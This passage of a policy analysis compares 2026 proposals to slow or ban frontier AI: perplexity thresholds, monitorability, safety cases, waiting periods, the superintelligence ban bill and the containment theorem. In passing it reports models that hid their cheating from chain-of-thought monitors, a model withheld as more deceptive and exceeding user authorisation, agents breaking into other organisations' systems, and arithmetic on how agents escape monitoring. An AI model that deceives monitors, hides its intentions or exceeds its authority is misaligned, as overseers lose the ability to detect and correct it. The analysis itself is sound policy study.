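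SB 53 and the EU's AI Act use training compute to identify the most capable models, but a better training method can produce an equally capable model with less compute. Perplexity avoids this problem. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR researcher who prefers perplexity because more efficient use of compute seems to explain much of the recent acceleration. But if Yann LeCun is right that superintelligence will come from a system that does not predict tokens, perplexity may not apply to it.

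It also compares poorly across laboratories, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, e^−80. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 80, their log-perplexities are

80/100 = 0.80 and 80/80 = 1.00

The models predict equally well, but on OpenAI's scale one would look like a recent system and the other like the original ChatGPT. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but the choice of text is also a problem. OpenAI measured its models on a snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of their training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI's models have probably seen a lot of similar code, and a rival's models have not. A fair comparison would need a test that an independent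 body kept secret from every developer.

The largest gap in perplexity as a measure is that it misses gains from reasoning. A model has the same perplexity whether it answers at once or works through a problem for an hour first, although the extra time lets it solve much harder problems. Pachocki includes this in his own list of the measure's weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph puts GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 at similar levels, although they were released almost three years apart. METR estimates that the length of the tasks OpenAI's models could complete rose about sixtyfold in that period. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed all of that progress.

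Perplexity also cannot show how far a model is ahead of people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. By this measure, AI passed the human level years ago. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time, which were much less capable than people at nearly everything else.

A limit would also give a company close to it a reason to score badly on the test, which the company could do by leaving text that resembled the test out of its training data. Perplexity is still useful for following one company's models over time, and OpenAI gave its competitors valuable information by publishing it. OpenAI accepts that a legal limit based on perplexity would need other tests as well.

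### Monitorability and safety cases

OpenAI wants the condition for going past the first threshold to concern monitorability, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The monitor is usually another AI system. A model that writes "I will cheat" in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before an answer, is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

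OpenAI chose this condition because its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. It found this with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called Astra's lack of monitorability alarming. It also reports that leaks about Astra's architecture briefly made the problem look even worse, and that Pachocki hurried to correct the impression before other companies could treat it as a reason to care less about monitorability. This is a small example of step 4, since customers do not see whether a model is easy to monitor and a company gains little by keeping it that way.

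Monitorability is the closest thing in either company's proposals to a design requirement. It is a property of the model that, unlike corrigibility, researchers can measure to some extent, by planting misbehaviour and counting how much of it a monitor catches. If a model cheats in 100 tasks, a monitor that catches 95% of cheating misses 5 cases. If the model stops writing down its intentions and the detection rate falls to 60%, the monitor misses 40. A standard could require a minimum detection rate, but it would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour researchers had thought to plant. Pachocki also expects models to become better at recognising tests.

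His proposed limit would hold until researchers reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to current methods of monitoring chains of thought. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. These details would determine how strict the limit was, since an easy milestone would change nothing and an unreachable one would permanently ban any system above the first threshold.

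OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, had already proposed a way for developers to justify going ahead. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given setting. Under the proposal, a developer would have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases a "north star", because a model's new abilities are harder to anticipate than the behaviour of an aircraft or a reactor.

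A safety case for a training run might start from the claim that the agents cannot harm anyone outside the company. The developer would support it with narrower claims, for example that the computers have no live internet connection, that other models have tried and failed to break out, and that a monitor would stop the run if one did. Critics could then attack each claim separately. Suppose the isolation fails in 10% of serious escape attempts, the monitor misses 10% of escapes, and staff respond too late to 5% of alarms. For simplicity, suppose that an agent has to get past all of these safeguards. If the failures are independent, the chance of an uncontrolled escape is

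0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 in 2,000

But they may not be independent, because an agent clever enough to break out may also be able to deceive the monitor. The true risk could then be many times higher. A reviewer should check the assumption of independence first.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends, among other safeguards, that developers keep unalterable records of what agents do and use monitoring software that can pause a run automatically. OpenAI also recommends that automated graders, which decide how much reward a model gets, not see the model's chain of thought. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a model they punished for writing about cheating learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. The grading rule is a rare example of a specific training practice that legislators could require and inspectors could check.

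The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. By 18 November OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to customers. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI had also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. In each case, though, the company that wanted to release the model also judged whether it was safe enough.

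### Anthropic's waiting period

Anthropic's proposals rely more on legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for a law on frontier models. With details from Common Dreams, a progressive news site, they are:

1. Companies assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine the model, and the government can block it if it is unsafe.
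3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A powerful new model has to wait before it can help to develop more capable ones.
5. Companies have to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The first principle would cover models that do research inside AI companies, which the AI Kill Switch Act and probably the EU's AI Act leave out. The fifth principle resembles OpenAI's second, but Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not named a concrete measure to replace perplexity.

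The fourth is the most original, and Amodei calls it a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to the passage that Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes in Turkish, a model with significantly higher capabilities would go through a waiting period in which people could study it but nobody could use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it considerably.

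If everything else happened instantly, a wait of W days would allow at most

365/W generations a year

A wait of W days per model generation limits a company to 365/W generations a year, which is about 4 at 90 days, 6 at 60 days and 26 at 14 days. If building each model also takes T days, the rate falls to 365/(W + T). With a T of 60 days, a company could produce about 6.1 generations a year without a wait, 4.9 with a 14-day wait and 2.4 with a 90-day wait. In practice the delay would be shorter than these figures imply, because older models could continue the research during the wait.

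The limit also applies to the number of generations, not to how much each one improves. If each generation were 20% better than the last by some measure, 4 generations would roughly double performance and 26 would multiply it by about 114. If each were twice as good as the last, 4 would multiply it by 16. A company could also try to avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable. The law would therefore need to count the total improvement since the last wait, which would require the kind of common measure that OpenAI is looking for.

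Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period itself. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that for the first 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on future ones. Safety research is exempt. The exemption is sensible, since the wait is meant to make the model safer, but safety research is hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. For example, training on human ratings began partly as alignment research and became the technique that made chatbots useful enough for people to pay for them.

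Fourteen days is also very little time to study a new model. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face breach 44 days after the attack ended, and its researchers already knew what they were looking for. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow an investigation of that length.

Other steps have slowed Anthropic down more. It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to its new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If that is right, AI is already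 speeding up its own development, which the waiting period would slow, though people are still directing the work. OpenAI agrees about where this process should stop. In September it said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement unless it can be done safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

### When it is too early to legislate

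Amodei has changed his mind about when the government should intervene. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, as cars and aeroplanes do, but warned that the science of testing AI was at an early stage. A year later, when California was considering SB 1047, Anthropic asked legislators to greatly narrow the enforcement allowed before harm had occurred.

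In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains why he thought binding rules were premature in 2023 and 2024. He refers to the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, it is easy to control, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so widespread that controlling it is slow and expensive. At the time, Amodei thought AI was still at the early stage, and he feared that a law would impose pointless duties and miss the most serious risks.

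His evidence is Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. He says that when a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, requirements that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the work, while some of the largest risks are not on the list. A company can rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, such as California's SB 53, hoping that legislators would learn from the disclosures what to regulate.

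SB 1047 gives this argument mixed support. Its shutdown duty would not have helped OpenAI while the company was unaware that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But legislators in 2024 were right to cover models in training and internal use, where the breaches of 2026 took place.

By June, Amodei thought the evidence was sufficient, because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a frontier model could threaten banks and infrastructure through cyberattacks. He proposed a testing system like the one for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) summarises this as a demand to go further than President Trump's executive order on AI. Amodei said stricter measures might become necessary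 later, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down because progress had accelerated since the summer as AI increasingly helped to build AI, and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He still thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He writes that studying the alignment of those early models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

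The comparison is too strong, because training on human ratings came from studying early models. The speed of his change is a greater difficulty. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act. If the evidence for a rule appears only months before the danger, a legislature that waits for it will act too late, even if it is convinced immediately. Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct. For AI, this could mean passing a law early but having its strictest duties begin only when models reach a certain threshold, and letting an agency revise the details. Amodei's adjustable waiting period follows this approach, though it also gives the agency a great deal of power.

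### The White House accord and Anthropic's draft bill

The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, though Trump described it as "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*).

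Despite its name, the accord mainly concerns how companies supervise themselves. Its commitments could apply equally well to a bank and set no limit on capability. The accord's importance may depend on the standards companies develop under it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that perplexity could contribute to these standards, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. A company that ignored such a standard would risk its reputation and might strengthen any later negligence suit against it, but no official could fine it for breaking the accord.

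Anthropic took a draft bill to Congress in October. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the government could block a release only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control.

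Anthropic said the bill represented the framework it had published in June, but the test for blocking a model had become much harder to meet. In June the government could act against "unacceptable risks", and automated research was one of the four areas to test. In October the risk had to be imminent, and automated research was not among the listed grounds for blocking a model. The word "imminently" matters most because, if step 3 is right and people have to secure control before a system becomes dangerous, a regulator limited to imminent harm would often have to wait until it was too late to act effectively. Amodei's November principles restore automated research through the waiting period, and would let the government block any model it judged unsafe.

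The proposals' chances of becoming law have improved since the election. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders want a bill on public concerns about AI when they take control of Congress in January, though Trump could veto it.

### Whose interests the proposals serve

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees with many of Amodei's ideas but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. In a public post on the day of Amodei's essay, he wrote that the company had so far supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams identifies this as the October draft and reports that it would have overridden some state laws. Amodei now promises to make the five principles one of his top priorities and to leave states largely free to pass stronger protections. Bullock suggests a fair test, which is for someone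 to write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

The companies can point to sacrifices they have already made. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the Bulgarian outlet Actualno reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, before the delay and in the same month that it first sold shares to the public. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% on the morning of Amodei's essay, so investors evidently did not expect the proposals to ruin the company. A commercial motive does not make a proposal wrong, but it is a good reason to have someone other than the companies write the definitions and exceptions.

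A related objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that companies with "armies of lawyers" would write rules that keep others out. He also objects that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile collection of reactions, reports his view. In his June framework, Amodei does briefly address officials, proposing to limit their power to four risks and asking for protection against political favouritism.

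The danger to competitors depends on the rule. A compute threshold would exempt most start-ups, but a start-up that grew past it would need auditors, evaluators and lawyers, which large companies can afford more easily. A capability limit would instead disadvantage the leaders, because slower companies could catch up and OpenAI would lose some of the advantage it has paid for. However, American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support, and OpenAI's common limits probably would too.

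Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worry about a subtler kind of regulatory capture. Since nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do in future, they expect regulators who judge models one at a time to approve dangerous ones. Companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". This objection is strong against Amodei's second principle, which relies on such judgements, but weaker against the waiting period, because an inspector can count days and check a company's logs without predicting what a model will do.

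Others think the proposals are too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, says Amodei's waiting periods are too short and would still let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement. By the arithmetic, 14 days is too short, and so is 90 days if each generation is a large advance. One reply is that the agency could extend the wait and that the fifth principle would stop companies whose safety work had fallen behind. Both safeguards would work only if officials were willing to delay a very valuable product. Some members of Congress want a ban on superintelligence instead.

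Foreign rivals are the hardest problem for both companies. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed American developers by the full 90 days, it would use up between a quarter and half of that lead, and another wait would follow with the next generation. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but the same reasoning also counts, less strongly, against his own speed limit. He would protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China while the two governments negotiate on safety.

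That combination could work for a few short delays. Over several years, it would require China to accept a similar limit and each side to verify that the other was complying. Embedded evaluators can see whether Anthropic uses a new model for research during its first 14 days, but nobody has arranged for such evaluators to work in Chinese laboratories, or for Chinese evaluators to work in American ones.

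## Prohibition until shown safe: the Statement on Superintelligence and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

OpenAI and Anthropic want to slow the development of more capable AI, but both intend to continue it. Supporters of a prohibition want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call for a ban that governments could lift under two conditions. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence.

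### From a safety requirement to a ban

The computer scientist Stuart Russell signed the Statement but denies that it is a ban "in the usual sense". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes him as calling it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that, according to its developers, could cause human extinction. Russell's logic is right, because a rule requiring proof of safety would forbid superintelligence only as long as nobody could prove it safe. Someone who wants a safety requirement and someone who wants a ban may therefore disagree only about whether engineers know how to control superintelligence.

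MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that no known design is safe enough. They point out that developers cannot give a model a goal by editing it, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can interpret well. Developers have also failed to solve easier problems. Users still talk models into breaking their rules, and models still cheat on tasks and lie. They think licensing would not help, because regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence either and so would have no sound basis for approving a design.

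Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. When a user tricks a model into explaining how to make a weapon, the model has obeyed a person too readily, which is almost the opposite of resisting control. Cheating and lying are more relevant, though Anthropic's automated researchers have reduced several faults of this kind in small models. The argument still depends on steps 2 and 3, that capable systems with wrong goals resist correction and that people will not get a second chance.

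It does not need certainty, however. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, but it would be alarming if 38% of engineers had doubts about a bridge.

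### The two conditions in the Statement

The Statement sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition on developing superintelligence. Scientists must broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support it. The Statement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Tens of thousands of people have signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice also signed.

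Such a broad coalition could help a law pass, but its members may disagree about when to lift the ban. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous, so a proof of safety would answer only part of his objection. Bengio wants scientists to learn how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone misuses them. Hardly any useful technology meets that standard, which is much stricter than the limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested for the risk of loss of control.

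The Statement does not name anyone to decide whether a scientific consensus exists. A government could commission a survey and require, say, 90% of researchers to judge a plan safe. The result would depend heavily on whom it asked. Safety researchers chose their field partly because they were worried, while many of the people who know most about frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. A high threshold would also let a small group of dissenters block the plan.

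An international panel like the one on climate change could weigh the evidence instead of counting opinions. But climate scientists reached their consensus by measuring the climate for decades, and nobody can measure a superintelligence before it exists. The panel would have to reason from theory and from weaker systems, which are poor evidence if step 3 is correct. The wording also makes the task harder, because a consensus that superintelligence "will be done" safely has to cover whether developers would follow a safe design, and a company in a hurry might not.

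Scher and colleagues suggest more concrete conditions, including an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, agreement among experts that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious development project under global monitoring. A panel could at least check the track record and the monitoring, but it would still have to judge whether success with weaker systems would carry over to superintelligence.

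Public support is easier to measure. In a national poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed from this that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because people who did not endorse the status quo may have had no opinion. The relevant figure is the 64%, which comes from an organisation that campaigns for the policy. The poll also covered only one country, although a superintelligence would affect everyone.

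### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Senate version of the bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, gives 3 September as the date of introduction. But on that date the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called the bill "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not released the full text.

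The definition changed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early summary, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That could have included chatbots already on sale. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' later press release, gives a narrower definition, under which a system must either exceed human performance across most domains or have sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

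Nobody could develop or deploy such a system, and the ban would have no expiry date. Unlike the Statement's prohibition, it would not end with proof of safety, so supporters of a safe superintelligence would have to get a repeal past Congress and the president. A permanent ban needs the premise that no design will ever be safe enough, or that people should not build a superintelligence even if it is safe. The sponsors mostly argue from recent failures, which support the weaker premise that no *known* design is safe enough.

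The bill would also pause development of advanced AI, which The Standard describes as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. This is the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 passed it in 2023. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems or deploy unreleased ones. Customers could presumably keep using the models they already had, but a developer that found a dangerous fault in one of those models could not retrain it to fix the fault unless the final law made an exception for repairs.

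The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established safety rules, so the president could influence how long it lasted. A president who opposed regulation could quickly staff the department with people who would write weak rules, and one who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty. A deadline for the rules, with the pause continuing if officials missed it, would reduce the first risk but not the second.

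After the pause, companies would need the department's permission to develop or distribute advanced models and its approval before deploying them. The department could inspect models, require changes, disconnect them from the internet, or have them disabled, Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains. Its officials would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The sponsors' examples are:

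- subverting shutdown commands
- carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks
- developing biochemical weapons
- developing new AI in place of people

Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar also mentioned the design of nuclear weapons and called recursive self-improvement a critical target of the bill. A rule against AI that develops new AI would affect companies immediately, since Anthropic's models already lead part of its research. Removing a capability is also harder than the list implies, partly because repairing software and attacking it take overlapping skills.

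The list is the part of the bill closest to a design requirement. It would make officials deal with a model's ability to defeat a kill switch, while the AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to have one. The department would also supervise the destruction of any illegally built superintelligence. If the sponsors are right that people could not control such a system, officials would probably be too late to destroy it, so the department's powers over training matter more than its powers over finished systems.

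Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Some offenders could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their assets and intellectual property, or a court could dissolve them, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". These penalties would deter executives far more than the fines in SB 1047 or the European rules, though they would also make vague wording more dangerous to honest researchers.

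Sanders justifies the bill mainly by the breaches of 2026, in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. His office also says that all three companies had promised to stop or pause development if it outpaced their safeguards, and accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to keep that promise. The accusation is less fair now, because OpenAI paused training later in September and Anthropic delayed its next model. The breaches are good evidence that companies supervise their agents badly, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban, since no agent is known to have resisted being switched off.

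Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who says superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not gamble on it. Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path and supports a ban "for the foreseeable future", which is closer to the Statement than to a permanent prohibition.

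Both versions of the bill are in committee and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Casar said in September that the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, and they have since won it. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants to take it up on the first day. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", so a veto is likely. He also told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. If they comply, the government will use nearly the same term for ordinary software that Sanders and Casar use for what their bill would criminalize.

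### How governments could enforce a prohibition

Scher and colleagues describe in detail how a worldwide ban might work. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of states, with an executive council initially made up of only those two countries. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions.

The coalition would limit training by the amount of computing power:

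| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold that would trigger the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is above the limit, so nobody could train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and guessing too high could lead to extinction. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

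To enforce the limits, officials would have to find the chips. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so new ones are fairly easy to track, but older ones would be harder to find. The coalition would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

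The number 16 makes sense in relation to the thresholds. Assume each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, roughly half its maximum speed at low precision. Sixteen of them would then need

10^22 / (16 × 10^15) = 625,000 seconds

or about a week to reach the lower threshold, and about two years to reach the upper one. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the rules, but only slowly.

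Better algorithms would soon undermine this arrangement. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. If a model needs C operations today, a model of equal ability will need

C / 3^t

after t years. A system that takes 10^24 operations now would take fewer than 10^22 after about 4.2 years, at which point no government would monitor its training. The 16 chips could train it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 7 on its own.

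The coalition would therefore prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, as well as research that would make the ban harder to verify. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research.

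Neither the Statement nor the sponsors' summary of their bill discusses this problem. A ban that limits only computing power would probably weaken within a few years, but one that also restricts research would interfere with universities and with what people may publish. Supporters of a ban who accept chip controls may not have considered research controls.

Surveillance this extensive could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power even more, since under present conditions perhaps one to ten people would control it. That reply is fair if superintelligence is close and someone manages to align it. If it is a century away, people would live under surveillance for that century and gain little from it. Narrow legal powers and joint control by several countries would reduce the danger but not remove it.

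They consider their plan technically sufficient if governments adopt it immediately, but some time has passed since they wrote that. The coalition is supposed to stop progress before AI can do much of the work of AI research, because a model that can do so is dangerous even if nobody trains another. Once such a model exists, officials would have to control how companies use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research suggests that such a model is close or already exists. A prohibition drafted now would need rules on using models for AI research, which would intrude much further into ordinary commercial life than rules on training alone.

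### The containment theorem

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, proves that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. A program that could do this would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Some people take this as mathematical proof that nobody can make a superintelligence safe.

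The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose a test always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses the test to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the answer is "halts", D runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", D halts. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the test predicts, so no test can always be right.

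To apply this to harm, suppose there were a test called Harm that always gave the right answer about whether a program would hurt someone. Take any program T with an input y, and write a new program Q that does two things in order:

1. Simulate T running on y, without letting it affect anything outside the simulation.
2. If the simulation ends, do something harmful.

Q reaches the harmful instruction only if T finishes, so

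Harm(Q) = yes if and only if T halts on y

Anyone with the test could solve the halting problem by building Q and testing it. Since that is impossible, the test cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that this matters for superintelligence because such a system could run any program, so predicting its behaviour would mean solving the halting problem for every program.

The proof is correct, but it only rules out a test that works for all programs. People can still prove things about particular programs. For example, they can prove that a program halts if it only adds two numbers and prints the result. Proof is also possible for the painkiller pump, whose verifier could check every dose. Tegmark and Omohundro's checker does not need a universal test, because it rejects any program that lacks a proof, including many harmless ones.

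The theorem also applies to ordinary software. No general test can determine whether an arbitrary program for flying a helicopter will crash the helicopter, yet engineers have proved important properties of software that flew on one. Strictly speaking, the halting problem is unsolvable only for machines with unlimited memory. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so a program running on it without outside input must halt or return to an earlier state within 2^n steps. This doesn't help in practice, because for only 300 bits that limit exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

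So the theorem is a poor argument for a permanent ban, but a better one for putting the burden of proof on developers. Because no universal test can sort safe systems from dangerous ones, it makes sense for a regulator to require developers to build systems that can be checked and to submit proof that they are safe. No company can currently do this for a frontier model, so the rule would amount to a ban today. The ban would end if research on guaranteed safe AI succeeded, which is how the Statement's prohibition is supposed to work.

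### Whether anyone can define the forbidden system

Critics of a ban can fairly ask how a court would recognise a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues add that no general test can determine this either, by a related theorem. The legal difficulty is more basic, because the proposals do not even describe the same thing:

| Text | Superintelligence is AI that... | What a court would have to settle |
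|---|---|---|
| The Statement | outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | Which tasks count |
| The bill's early summary | matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Whether current chatbots qualify |
| The bill's later definition | exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Whether "humans" means average people or the best experts |
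| Scher and colleagues | is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | Whether one weak skill exempts it |

GPT-6 Astra probably beats an average person in most academic subjects but does not beat the best specialist in each. A prosecutor who compared it with average people might conclude that OpenAI had already committed the crime. The part of the definition about disempowering humanity avoids this comparison but is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could do it. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and a 20-year sentence would encourage defendants to challenge the law on that ground.

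Supporters can reply that the definition only states the goal. Officials would mostly enforce limits on things they can count, such as operations and chips, and would set them well below the level at which anyone expects superintelligence. Police enforce speed limits in a similar way, without having to prove that a driver was about to crash. This answers most of the objection, but companies would have to give up many systems that are clearly not superintelligent, and a lower limit would rule out more of them. Congress could limit criminal prosecution to people who knowingly exceeded a numerical limit or evaded an inspection.

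### Whether development would move abroad

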